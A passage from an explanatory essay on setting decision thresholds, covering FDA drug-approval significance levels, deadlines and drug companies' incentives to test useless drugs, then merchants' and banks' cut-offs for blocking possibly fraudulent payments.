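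The two sides also seem to have classified approvals differently. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA deputy director said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the corrected study, the share was 28%.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with a longer sample and found strong evidence that deadlines affect the timing of approvals. For important drugs under a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, a pattern that did not exist before 1992. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

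The evidence that deadlines made drugs less safe is weaker. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and spend all the available time on difficult ones, so drugs approved near a deadline could be riskier even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease and the drug's novelty, but they could not observe everything that worried a reviewer. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, say that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they had corrected the data and accounted for other explanations. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had disputed the 2008 study, so this was not an independent check either.

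Other studies of faster reviews also conflict. Mary Olson found that shorter review times between 1990 and 1995 were associated with more serious side effects, but Ernst Berndt and colleagues found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn was about the same before and after 1992. Even if Carpenter's corrected figures are right, the extra risk amounts to about nine drugs with serious problems between 1993 and 2005. Some of those drugs stayed on the market with a warning and may have done more good than harm. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines could be worthwhile if the gains from speed are large enough.

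### Why regulators may be too cautious

Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide, received an award from President Kennedy. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children in other countries, a figure that is approximate because few countries had registers of birth defects. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide, and had not rejected it, when the harm came to light. The agency might well have approved it eventually. The 1962 amendments, which Congress passed because of thalidomide, might not have stopped it either, because they required proof that a drug worked and thalidomide was an effective sedative.

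Thalidomide's victims were easy to identify because their defects were rare and distinctive, but the people harmed by a drug's delay usually can't be identified. The family of an American who died of a stroke in 1970 could not know whether a British blood-pressure drug would have saved him, and probably didn't know the drug existed. A regulator can therefore expect more blame for a wrongful approval than for a delay, even if both do the same harm.

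In the calculation for the 1,000 candidate drugs, the best α is 1.1% if both errors are equally bad for the public. A regulator who receives only a fifth as much blame for missing a working drug as for approving a useless one would prefer an α of about 0.26%. About two useless drugs would then pass instead of ten, but the trials would miss 33 working drugs instead of 17. The total harm to the public would be about 30% higher, and most of the additional people harmed would never know that a working drug had been rejected.

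Rofecoxib is a partial exception to this argument. Its victims were as hard to identify as those of a delayed drug, because it caused a common disease. Fear of blame should make a regulator most cautious about rare and distinctive side effects, which aren't necessarily the ones that kill the most people.

Regulators also face pressure to approve drugs. Carpenter and colleagues note that when the FDA misses a deadline, everyone can see it and the agency could lose fees. The damage to its reputation from a bad decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. In 2008, company fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA planned to spend on reviewing new drugs. Patient groups as well as companies had wanted the law that created these fees. Janet Woodcock, then head of drug evaluation at the FDA, denied that deadlines affected safety and said the agency could always refuse a drug if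 it had doubts.

Patients can be especially influential when they have a fatal disease, few treatments and an organisation to represent them. In March 2022, for example, the FDA's advisers narrowly voted against Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. After patients campaigned for it, the advisers met again and voted in favour, and the FDA approved the drug that September on the basis of one trial with 137 patients. People waiting for such a drug are as visible as the victims of a harmful one. The bias towards caution is therefore probably strongest for drugs whose future patients don't yet know they will need them, such as those that prevent strokes.

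### Drugs whose benefit later trials did not confirm

Relyvrio failed in a larger trial in 2024, and the company withdrew it that spring. By then, patients had been taking it for about 18 months at a list price of about $158,000 a year, and its sales in 2023 alone were about $381 million. For most patients, the main harms were probably the expense and the false hope, which Montazerhodjat and Lo's model leaves out because it counts only harm to health.

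Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval and had more than five years of follow-up. Only 20 had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had nevertheless given regular approval to 29 of the 46, in some cases because the drug had again improved a surrogate endpoint.

The other 26 uses may still have had value, since some trials were still under way and others could have missed a real benefit. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that two of its drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy had missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial. The drugs had been on sale since 2019 and 2021, so patients and insurers had spent years paying for drugs whose benefit the company still had not demonstrated.

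Public insurers pay much of the cost. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion over four years on accelerated-approval drugs with overdue confirmatory trials. Some of those drugs may prove to work, so the figure is not an estimate of waste. Patients often pay part of the cost too. Someone with traditional Medicare and no supplementary insurance generally pays 20% of the cost of an infused cancer drug, whether or not it helps.

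## How drug companies respond to the threshold

Companies know the threshold when they choose which drugs to test. They have more reason to test poor drugs when it is lenient, and less reason to test good ones when it is strict. The base rate therefore depends on the threshold, although the calculations so far have taken the pool of candidate drugs as given.

### The break-even significance level

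Suppose that a company knows its drug is useless. A trial still gives the drug a chance α of approval, so the company gains on average from running it if

α × profit from approval > cost of the trial

Profit here means what the company earns from the drug before subtracting the cost of the trial, so the break-even level of α is the trial's cost divided by the profit. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, shows that a regulator who sets α at this level can keep out every company that expects its drug to do harm.

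Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, assume that a trial costs $200 million and that a useless drug earns $800 million if approved. A company testing a useless drug would then break even at a 25% threshold. At the 27.9% threshold that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for pancreatic cancer, the trial would bring in $223 million on average, so it would be worth running. At 2.5%, it would bring in only $20 million, an average loss of $180 million. Repeating the trial until it succeeded would not help, because every attempt would lose the same amount on average.

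Break-even levels vary widely between drugs. In his lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) divides an average trial cost of $119.2 million by a profit of $802 million to get a break-even level of 14.9%. The $802 million is the average research spending per approved drug, which an earlier study found to be about equal to profit. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, which lowers their break-even level to 2.7%.

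### Why the pool cannot be held fixed

Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated their 27.9% threshold by assuming that half of the candidates work. Suppose that companies test 100 working drugs for pancreatic cancer and 100 useless ones. About 99 working drugs and 28 useless ones pass, so 22% of the approved drugs are useless. But if the break-even level is 25%, companies would also gain from testing drugs they had already given up on. If they tested 900 of these and none of them worked, 279 useless drugs would pass in total, and 74% of the approved drugs would be useless.

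A regulator who noticed the change could recalculate the threshold for the new pool, in which only 9% of the drugs work. The best α for the same trial would be about 8%. At that level the abandoned drugs would no longer be worth testing, so companies would withdraw them. The share of candidates that work would then return to half, and the formula would again give 27.9%. The regulator would do better to anticipate the response and set α just below 25%. By Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures, this would raise the expected harm by less than 1%.

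Whether an α of 27.9% would attract drugs that companies know to be useless depends on what the trial costs. With 2,054 patients at about $130,000 each, a typical figure for cancer trials, the trial would cost about $270 million. The break-even level would then be about 33%, so an α of 27.9% would not attract such drugs.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, cite an estimate that 30,000 drugs are abandoned for every one that reaches a phase III trial, the large, late-stage trial that usually serves as the pivotal one. In an early draft of his theory, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) argues that this imbalance can justify strict significance levels that otherwise look arbitrary. Without it, a regulator who used minimax regret would have to consider wrongful approvals 102 times as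 bad as missed cures to justify a one-sided 5% test.

Setting α at the break-even level suits a regulator who wants to guard against the worst possible pool of drugs. Tetenov proves that a regulator with a prior about the pool should set α somewhat higher. In his model, drugs range continuously from harmful to beneficial, so raising α slightly above the break-even level attracts drugs that are only slightly worse than existing treatments. It also raises the chance of approval for every good drug. As the share of bad drugs in the pool approaches 100%, the best α falls to the break-even level.

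### What a company's spending reveals

A company that pays for a trial reveals something about its drug. If it spends $200 million for a chance of earning $800 million, it must think that approval is at least 25% likely. With α at 2.5%, the possibility that the drug is useless can contribute at most 2.5 of those 25 percentage points. The chance that an approved drug is useless is therefore at most 10%. In general, Bates and colleagues show that

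false discovery rate ≤ α × profit ÷ cost of the trial

The regulator doesn't need a prior to use this bound. Companies don't have to judge their drugs correctly either, because a version of the bound holds for any group of companies that does not expect to lose money overall. Bates and colleagues argue that drug companies meet this condition because they stay in business. However, their proof assumes that every trial has the same cost and reward. In practice, profits on some drugs could offset losses on many poor bets.

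They recommend setting α at about a quarter of the break-even level, which keeps the false discovery rate below 25%. For the $200 million trial, α would be 6.25%. The 25% is a target for the FDA, not an estimate of how many of its approved drugs are useless. For the agency's two-trial standard, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total, they calculate a maximum false discovery rate of 1.25% for a drug that would earn $1 billion and 12.5% for one that would earn $10 billion. For a drug that would earn $100 billion, there is no meaningful limit, because even a useless one would be worth testing.

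Bates and colleagues accept a rate as high as 25% because they think a missed cure usually harms society more than a wrongful approval does. They base this on the journal version of Montazerhodjat and Lo's analysis, which counts every missed cure as the loss of a complete cure. Someone who rejects that assumption can still use their bound, but should choose a lower target.

The bound also helps check assumed base rates. In the example where 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, the average candidate has an 11% chance of passing. If each trial cost $200 million, companies would need to earn about $1.8 billion from each approved drug to break even. A 10% base rate is therefore plausible for drugs that would earn that much, but not for drugs that would earn much less.

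Shi and colleagues tighten the bound by taking the trial's power into account. At 90% power, a company that expects only to break even on the $200 million trial must think its drug has at least a 26% chance of working, and the maximum false discovery rate falls from 10% to 7.4%. They also allow for companies that dislike risk and demand better odds before they run a trial. The table gives some of their results for companies with $5 billion of initial wealth, when a useless drug would earn $800 million:

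| α | Profit from a working drug | Bound from Bates and colleagues | Risk-neutral company | Highly risk-averse company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1 billion | 2.5% | 2% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | $25 billion | 62.5% | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 5% | $1 billion | 25% | 20% | 18.8% |
| 5% | $25 billion | none | 88.6% | 78.3% |

These bounds assume that companies know the odds that their drugs work, that they all dislike risk equally, and that working drugs earn at least as much as useless ones. Nobody can tighten the general bound without further assumptions, because some mix of companies would come arbitrarily close to it.

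The high figures for lucrative drugs come from long shots. If a working drug would earn $25 billion, a risk-neutral company would test one with less than a 1% chance of working, even at an α of 0.5%. A threshold that deters companies from testing drugs they know to be useless can therefore still leave them willing to test drugs they merely expect to fail. Some of these long shots may be well worth testing, since a drug that earns $25 billion may also do a great deal of good.

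### Effective drugs that nobody tests

A strict threshold also discourages companies with good drugs, because it makes trials more likely to fail or more expensive to run. Peltzman counted fewer new drugs after 1962, which is consistent with this effect. The next table shows how much a drug would have to earn before a company would test it, if each trial costs $200 million and has the same sensitivity as in the example of 1,000 drugs. In the last row, the company runs the second trial only if the first succeeds.

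| Rule | Profit needed if the company knows the drug works | Profit needed if it knows the drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| One trial, α = 27.9% | $201 million | $0.7 billion |
| One trial, α = 10% | $205 million | $2 billion |
| One trial, α = 2.5% | $222 million | $8 billion |
| One trial, α = 0.1% | $357 million | $200 billion |
| Two trials, α = 2.5% in each | $469 million | $328 billion |

For a drug that would earn $300 million, the main danger is missing an effective treatment. A company would test an effective drug at an α of 2.5%, but not at 0.1% or if the FDA required two trials. It would not test an ineffective drug unless α exceeded 67%. For a drug that would earn $10 billion, the main danger is approving one that doesn't work. Companies would test an effective drug under any of these rules, but with one trial at an α of 2.5%, they would also expect to profit from testing ineffective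 drugs.

This gives the two-trial rule another advantage for the most lucrative drugs. Under that rule, a useless drug is worth testing only if its profit would reach $328 billion. Under the FDA's one-trial default, the figure is $8 billion, before counting confirmatory evidence. Keytruda, a cancer drug, had sales of more than $25 billion in 2023. If companies could produce the confirmatory evidence for 18% of useless drugs, as in the earlier example, the one-trial figure would rise to about $44 billion.

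For less lucrative drugs, requiring a second trial mainly discourages testing. Few companies are certain that their drug works. A company that thinks its drug has a 26% chance of working would need to earn about $1.2 billion from it to justify testing under the two-trial rule, compared with $800 million under the one-trial rule.

Companies can respond to a strict threshold by enrolling more patients. At an α of 0.1%, restoring 90% power takes about 1.8 times as many. The larger trial raises a working drug's chance of approval by 34 percentage points and, if cost rises in proportion to enrollment, costs an extra $164 million. The company gains from this only if the drug would earn more than about $480 million. Drugs for smaller markets would get smaller trials, and more of those that work would fail.

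Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, include this choice of trial size in their model. They assume that each company knows exactly how effective its drug is and aims only to maximise expected profit. They also assume that revenue does not depend on how well the drug works, and that the regulator knows the costs and revenues. They define a critical α at which a company whose drug is exactly as good as existing treatments would break even. Below this level, no company tests an inferior drug, so lowering α further prevents no wrongful approvals and only reduces the number of good drugs approved. The best α is therefore never below the critical level, whatever the relative harm of the two errors.

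For a cancer drug with $5 billion in revenue, Hossain and colleagues put the break-even level between 10% and 20%. They conclude that the conventional 5% suits drugs with roughly the median revenue and is too strict for less lucrative ones. But their estimate of fixed costs, about $650 million for a typical cancer drug, includes research done before the trial. A company with an abandoned drug has already spent that money, so it will ignore it when deciding whether to run a trial. If the company counts only the $200 million cost of a trial, the break-even level for a $5 billion drug is 4%, close to the conventional 5%.

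Their model also shows why a regulator can't judge its threshold from failed trials alone. When the regulator raises α, companies may start testing drugs with small benefits they would previously have abandoned. Many of these drugs will fail their trials, so the share of effective drugs that fail can rise even though the total number of missed cures falls.

Governments can make drugs for small markets more attractive without changing α. Tetenov's example is the US Orphan Drug Act, which in effect lowers the cost of testing drugs for rare diseases and raises the profit from selling them. According to the think tank FREOPP, drugs for rare diseases made up 48% of those in phase III trials in 2020 but only 11% of US drug spending. FREOPP argues that low development costs drive innovation more than high prices do, but the act changed both, so these figures don't show which mattered more. Such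 support also lowers the break-even level. Halving a $200 million trial cost and doubling a $300 million profit would lower it from 67% to 17%.

### Different thresholds for different drugs

Bates and colleagues recommend different thresholds for different drugs because break-even levels differ so much. But companies would want to understate their expected profits to get a more lenient threshold. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes a menu of contracts designed so that each company's choice reveals what it knows about its drug and gives it the appropriate threshold.

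Another proposal would make a company's permitted profit depend on the strength of its evidence. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Bates, Jordan and colleagues measure evidence with an *e-value*, a score that averages at most 1 if the drug is useless. A useless drug then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring 20 or more, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of scoring 100 or more. Suppose a company spends $200 million on a trial and may earn $2 billion if the score reaches 20, plus another $10 billion if it reaches 100. A useless drug would earn at most $100 million on average from each of these amounts. The total of $200 million is no more than the trial's cost, so the company can't expect to profit.

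*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to trials that a company can stop at any time, with rewards that grow as evidence accumulates. The FDA could not apply such a contract directly because it decides whether a company may sell a drug, not how much the company may earn. But it could approve a drug for a small group of patients first and for more patients after stronger results.

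### Whether companies would test useless drugs

In 2018, Vinay Prasad, who later helped announce the FDA's one-trial default, warned that approvals based on single trials could reward companies for testing useless drugs. He, McCabe and Mailankody calculated in *Low-value approvals and high prices might incentivize ineffective drug development* that a company could hypothetically profit from trials of chemically inert compounds. Twenty cancer trials at $22 million each would cost $440 million and produce one false success on average, while a typical new cancer drug had brought in $1.67 billion within about four years. They added that real drugs in development were certainly better than inert ones.

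The trade newsletter The Cancer Letter asked three anonymous experts to review the calculation and published their responses as *Reviews of Prasad’s “thought experiment”*. One objected that half of all false positives favour the control group, so a company would need 40 trials. This reviewer also added the cost of earlier trials and counted only 30% of the revenue as profit, which turned the gain into a loss of about $1 billion. Another pointed out that most useless drugs would fail in phase II.

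Prasad and McCabe replied that companies often test existing drugs against new cancers, so they have already paid for the early trials. They added that sales continue for about ten more years, bringing total revenue to about $5.4 billion. On those figures, a company would recover the cost of 40 phase III trials if it kept about 16% of the revenue after paying for manufacturing and marketing. The reviewers were right about the arithmetic, but the strategy could still be profitable for a drug that had already passed its early trials.

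Companies usually don't know whether their drugs work, and this can weaken the deterrent. In an example from Tetenov's 2014 draft, a drug has a 90% chance of being harmful and earning nothing, and a 10% chance of being beneficial and earning ten times as much as a drug with no effect. Even at the break-even α, the company gains on average from testing it, although the regulator expects approval to do more harm than good. Tetenov proves that the deterrent still works for uncertain companies if, among other conditions, each improvement in a drug adds no more profit than the last. This profit condition is doubtful in an industry where a few drugs earn far more than the rest.

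The threat of lawsuits, a damaged reputation or insurers' refusal to pay can make useless drugs less profitable and so raise the break-even level. Bates and colleagues therefore expect the true false discovery rate to be lower than their bound. But insurers don't restrict expensive drugs consistently. Healthcare Economist (2026), a health economics blog, cites a study of US commercial health plans in which the odds of restrictive coverage were about 4.5 times as high for drugs costing $100,000 to $175,000 per year of healthy life gained as for drugs costing less than $100,000, but only about twice as high for drugs costing more than $175,000. Insurers also rely on trial results, which make a useless drug look effective if it passes by luck.

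A drug can earn a lot before a later trial fails to confirm its benefit, as Relyvrio did. Axios' *When an expensive drug turns out to be a dud* (2019) describes Lartruvo, which received accelerated approval but turned out not to work. Walid Gellad, who studies the drug industry, told Axios that in such cases "nobody gets their money back". If a confirmatory trial exposed a useless drug early enough to halve its profit from $800 million to $400 million, the break-even level for a $200 million trial would rise from 25% to 50%. Prompt confirmatory trials therefore also discourage companies from gambling on useless drugs.

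## Deciding which payments to block

A merchant who ships goods to someone using a stolen card usually loses both the payment and the goods. More checks would prevent much of this fraud, but McKenzie argues that past a certain point they cost a merchant more than they save. He compares a head of fraud prevention who aims for zero fraud to a head of marketing who aims to spend nothing, because both would be cutting an expense that brings in customers.

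### Checks, customers and profit margins

Even small checks put some buyers off. Merchants ask for a billing address partly to verify the card, and McKenzie says that removing fields from a checkout form nearly always raises the share of visitors who buy. Most visitors are honest, so most of the people who give up are honest too.

How much fraud a merchant should accept depends on its profit margin. Suppose an item sells for $100. If the margin is 10%, the item costs $90 to supply, and one fraud cancels the profit from nine honest sales. If the margin is 90%, the item costs $10 to supply, and the profit from one honest sale covers the losses from nine frauds. McKenzie therefore predicts that software companies and streaming services, whose margins are often above 90%, will tolerate far more fraud than companies that sell phones or game consoles. A hardware seller may hold every first-time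 order until someone has spoken to the buyer.

Thresholds can also differ between products in the same shop. In *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, a later commentary on his own essay, McKenzie points out that American pharmacies lock up razor blades but give vaccines with less hassle, because thieves can resell only the blades.

The prediction about margins is less reliable for cheap digital products, because merchants also pay a fee when a cardholder disputes a payment. Suppose a $10 game earns $9 of profit and the fee is $20. Refusing an honest buyer costs the merchant $9, and accepting a fraudster costs $21, which is the $1 cost of the game plus the fee. The merchant should refuse any order with more than a 30% chance of being fraudulent, whereas the cut-off would be 90% without the fee.

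### Trust as a substitute for checking

McKenzie adapted the title of his essay from a line by Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist. In *Lying for Money* (2018), Davies describes fraud as an "equilibrium quantity", which depends on how much effort people put into checking. Because precautions take money or effort, people rely on trust until they expect to lose more to fraud than they would spend on precautions. A reader who reviewed the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) sold trading cards on eBay, where false claims of non-delivery might cost $5 on 5% of sales, or an average of 25 cents per sale. Delivery confirmation cost 50 cents per sale, so the reviewer did without it.

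Davies's main example is Silk Road, an illegal online drug market. Buyers could pay into escrow, where the marketplace held their money until the drugs arrived. Dealers disliked the delay, partly because bitcoin could fall in the meantime, and offered better prices to buyers who paid directly. Many buyers accepted, and some dealers eventually took a last round of payments and disappeared.

Checking every transaction would be far too expensive. In the Rhodes Center Podcast's *How Fraud Explains the Economy*, Davies recalls estimating that investigating every transaction between banks in London would take nearly everyone who had ever qualified as a chartered financial analyst, plus every chartered accountant in England, Wales and Scotland. Each of them might find two or three crooked transactions a year.

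Where most people are honest, precautions are worth less, so fewer people take them and fraud becomes easier. Davies calls this the "Canadian Paradox". Canada is a high-trust country, yet *Forbes* once called Vancouver the scam capital of the world. In Greece, where trust is lower, shipowners make multimillion-dollar deals on a handshake, but only with people they know. The evidence for the paradox is thin. Davies admits that nobody can properly measure whether Canada has more fraud than other countries, and he says in the podcast that high-trust societies can also have little fraud.

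The amount of fraud that people settle for isn't necessarily the best amount either. Each Silk Road buyer who skipped escrow got a better price, but together these buyers made it more profitable for dealers to disappear with the money. Davies notes that a government could have made escrow compulsory, which an illegal market cannot do.

### Amazon's rule for a single order

Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. They reject the obvious rule of multiplying the price by the probability of fraud and investigating orders above a fixed amount. Under that rule, Amazon would investigate almost every expensive order and delay many honest customers. They compare the expected profit from each decision instead:

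| | Honest customer | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the order | *vm* | −*vd* |
| Investigate it | −*c* − *f* | −*c* |

Here *v* is the value of the order, *m* is the profit margin and *d* is the share of the value that the merchant loses to a fraud. The investigation costs *c*, and offending an honest customer costs *f*, for example in lost future business. If *s* is the probability of fraud, the merchant should pass the order when

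*vm*(1 − *s*) − *vds* > −*c* − *f*(1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives

*s* < (*vm* + *c* + *f*) ÷ (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*)

Butler and colleagues write the same cut-off as

*s* < 1 − (*vd* − *c*) ÷ (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*)

This is the general cut-off formula, with *vm* + *c* + *f* as the cost of a false alarm and *vd* − *c* as the cost of a missed fraud. If *c* and *f* are zero and the merchant loses only the cost of supplying the goods in a fraud, then *d* = 1 − *m* and the cut-off equals the profit margin. A seller with a 10% margin should refuse orders with more than a 10% chance of fraud, while a seller with a 90% margin should refuse only those with more than a 90% chance.

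Suppose a merchant receives a $500 order that would earn a 10% margin if honest and lose 90% of its value if fraudulent. Investigating an order costs $5, and offending an honest customer costs $20. A false alarm therefore costs $75, including the $50 of lost profit, while missing a fraud costs $445 more than investigating it. Investigating is the better choice only when the chance of fraud exceeds 75 ÷ (75 + 445), or 14.4%. At a 12% chance, the merchant loses an average of $10 by passing the order and $22.60 by investigating it.

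### When the sale survives the investigation

The formula assumes that the merchant loses the sale whenever it investigates an honest order, but most investigated orders seem to go through. In the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a survey of 1,278 merchants, companies reported checking an average of 21% of orders by hand and declining only 18% of those.

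If the honest customer still buys, a false alarm costs only *c* + *f*, and the cut-off becomes

(*c* + *f*) ÷ (*vd* + *f*)

For the $500 order, this is 25 ÷ 470, or 5.3%. If one in ten honest customers gave up during the investigation, the cut-off would be 6.3%. The difference between the two formulas grows with the size of the order:

| Order value | Cut-off if the sale is lost | Cut-off if the sale survives |
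|---|---|---|
| $50 | 43% | 38% |
| $100 | 29% | 23% |
| $500 | 14.4% | 5.3% |
| $2,000 | 11.1% | 1.4% |

For very small payments, an investigation costs more than the fraud. At $5 per investigation, this merchant should never investigate an order below about $5.56. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) studies an extreme case, the payments that AI agents make on their own, with a median of $0.007. A $1 human review would cost 143 times as much as the median payment. Running the detector on the test payments cost $138 and protected $18. The paper concludes that people should review an agent once enough evidence has built up, instead of reviewing single payments. The problem largely disappears when the median payment is above about $0.50.

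Banks that check transfers can justify much lower cut-offs than shops. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent transfer and pays a fixed cost to investigate a transfer and contact the customer. With *d* at 1 and *f* at zero, the formula for a surviving sale reduces to *c* ÷ *v*. For a €1,000 payment and a €10 check, the cut-off is 1%. If the payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, the expected loss is €100, so the bank should block it even though it is probably honest. A shop with a 10% margin that would lose the sale should accept the same payment, because its cut-off would be 11%.

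At a cut-off of 1%, the bank contacts 99 honest customers for every fraudster among the payments that barely meet the cut-off. Höppner and colleagues leave the cost of annoying honest customers out of their calculation, though they note that a bank could include it. The payment with a 10% chance of fraud should go through only if annoying an honest customer costs the bank more than €100.

These rules also require accurate probabilities, but many detectors only rank payments from least to most suspicious. If only one in 200 payments with a score of 10% is fraudulent, the expected loss on the €1,000 payment is €5, and the €10 check isn't worth making.

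### Why overall fraud is far below the cut-off

As with approved drugs, most accepted orders are well clear of the cut-off, so far fewer than 14.4% of them will be fraudulent. Suppose a merchant receives 10,000 orders of $500 each:

| Chance of fraud | Orders | Frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 |
| 2% | 800 | 16 |
| 10% | 150 | 15 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 |

With the 14.4% cut-off, the merchant passes the first three groups. They contain 40 frauds among 9,950 orders, a fraud rate of 0.4%. With the 5.3% cut-off, the merchant also investigates the third group, and the rate falls to about 0.26%. If a merchant with a 10% margin treated the cut-off as a target and let fraud reach 10% of all orders, it would make no profit.

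### What false alarms cost

Card data from the Spanish bank BBVA show how much the best detector depends on the assumed costs. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* compared the bank's existing detector with a new one on 1.852 million payments, with each set to catch about 89% of frauds:

| Detector | False alarms | Cost of false alarms | Cost of missed fraud | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
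| Existing | 289,124 | €319,000 | €125,000 | €445,000 |
| New | 53,592 | €39,000 | €639,000 | €678,000 |
| New, adjusted for payment size | 133,254 | €184,000 | €72,000 | €255,000 |

The existing detector flagged about 16% of honest payments. The rate for ordinary customers was probably lower, because every card in the test had suffered fraud at some point.

The first version of the new detector cut false alarms by more than 80% but cost more overall, because it missed larger frauds. The researchers then multiplied each payment's fraud probability by its amount before applying the threshold, which is equivalent to Höppner and colleagues' rule. This more than doubled the new detector's false alarms but reduced the total cost by over 60%.

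That result depends on false alarms costing little. The researchers assumed that customers would complete half of the blocked sales on a second try, and that the bank would lose only its 1.75% fee on the rest. If they had counted a 10% profit margin for the merchant instead of the bank's fee, false alarms would have cost about €225,000 without the adjustment and €1.05 million with it. The unadjusted version would then have been the cheapest of the three.

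Researchers disagree about which error is worse. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) treats a false alarm as 13 times as bad as a missed fraud, because an offended customer may take years of business elsewhere. *SecureBank* (2025) treats a missed fraud as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but calls this an experimental assumption. The first ratio implies blocking a payment only when the probability of fraud exceeds 93%, while the second implies blocking it above 2%.

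A weight of 13 seems too high for most shops. On a $100 order with a 10% margin and a $5 investigation, each false alarm would have to cost the shop about $1,090 in future profit to justify that weight. In a 2015 report by the research firm Javelin, which the BBVA study cites, 32% of shoppers stopped buying from a merchant after a declined payment and 26% bought less. If an average customer would have brought in $100 of future profit, and those who bought less halved their spending, the average loss would be $45 per false alarm. Using this figure instead of $20 raises the cut-off for the $500 order from 14.4% to 18.3%.

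### How often merchants and banks decline honest payments

Nobody knows exactly how many legitimate payments are declined, because a merchant who refuses an order often never learns whether it was legitimate. In the Merchant Risk Council survey, merchants said they rejected an average of 5.2% of orders on suspicion of fraud, and that 3.5% of accepted orders turned out to be fraudulent. About 65% of the merchants put their false alarm rate between 2% and 10%. Some may have meant a share of flagged orders rather than of all orders, since a rate near 10% of all orders would be well above the average rejection rate.

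The 3.5% is more than 200 times the European Banking Authority's figure for the share of card payments that are fraudulent. The survey covers only online sales, which are riskier than sales in shops, and it averages many companies' estimates instead of counting payments. Some merchants may also have included customers who falsely dispute their own purchases.

The council's own members reported fewer errors of both kinds. They rejected 2.8% of orders, and well under 1% of the orders they accepted were fraudulent. Other large merchants rejected 5.2% and reported that about 4% of the orders they accepted were fraudulent. A stricter threshold can't explain this difference, because it would have raised the members' rejection rate. The members may have better detectors, since they screen 83% of orders automatically, compared with 52% at the other large companies. They also sell different products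 and are more often based in North America, so their customers may be less risky.

Surveys of consumers also suggest that declines are common. American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks* reports that 20% of the 5,000 people Javelin surveyed in October 2025 said a card payment had been declined because of suspected fraud in the previous 12 months. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* found that mistaken declines affected 6.7% of consumers in 2017. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the newer one may include payments that really were fraudulent. PYMNTS's *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation* reports that the share of consumers who had a payment declined for any reason in the past month rose by 15% in the year to November 2025.

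Comparing the value of falsely declined sales with fraud losses exaggerates the case that merchants are too strict. People who make that case often cite an older Javelin estimate, which put falsely declined sales at $118 billion in one year and actual card fraud at $9 billion, according to Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says*. The $118 billion is the value of the sales, not the profit on them. If half of the customers paid another way and the average margin was 10%, merchants lost about $5.9 billion in profit. The $9 billion also leaves out the fraud that the same checks prevented.

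The ratio of the two totals is about 13, the same as the weight in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*. If the weight comes from these totals, it was derived incorrectly, because a threshold should be based on the cost of a single error of each kind, and the totals also depend on how many errors occurred.

### Codes, calls and other cheap checks

A merchant can check a suspicious order before deciding whether to accept it, by texting the buyer a code to type in or telephoning before shipping. McKenzie explains that such checks particularly hurt organised fraudsters, because phone numbers and calls are expensive to arrange for thousands of fake identities. Amazon asks customers to retype their full card number when they add a new delivery address. A fraudster who has broken into an account can see only the last four digits, while the owner usually has the card at hand.

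These checks, often called *step-up checks*, make false alarms much cheaper. Suppose that texting a code costs 5 cents and causes $1 worth of annoyance, that 3% of honest buyers give up, and that the code stops 80% of fraudsters. For the $500 order, a false alarm then costs $2.55 instead of $75. The best policy has three levels:

| Chance of fraud | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7% | Pass the order |
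| 0.7% to 46% | Send a code |
| Above 46% | Investigate, and probably lose the sale |

Without the code, the merchant would investigate every order above 14.4%. The code lets many honest customers complete orders they would otherwise have lost, and it stops frauds that the merchant would otherwise have let through. If fraudsters learned to get around the code and it stopped only 40% of them, the range for sending one would shrink to between 1.4% and 21%.

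The calculation is sensitive to how many honest buyers give up. In Javelin's 2025 survey, 70% of people whose payments had been declined thought such declines were necessary, and the firm's analyst told American Banker that consumers accept more inconvenience than banks realise. But people may approve of security checks in a survey and still abandon a purchase at one. A merchant can measure how many give up by requiring codes for a random half of similar orders and comparing how many buyers in each half finish.

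### Fraudsters just under the cut-off

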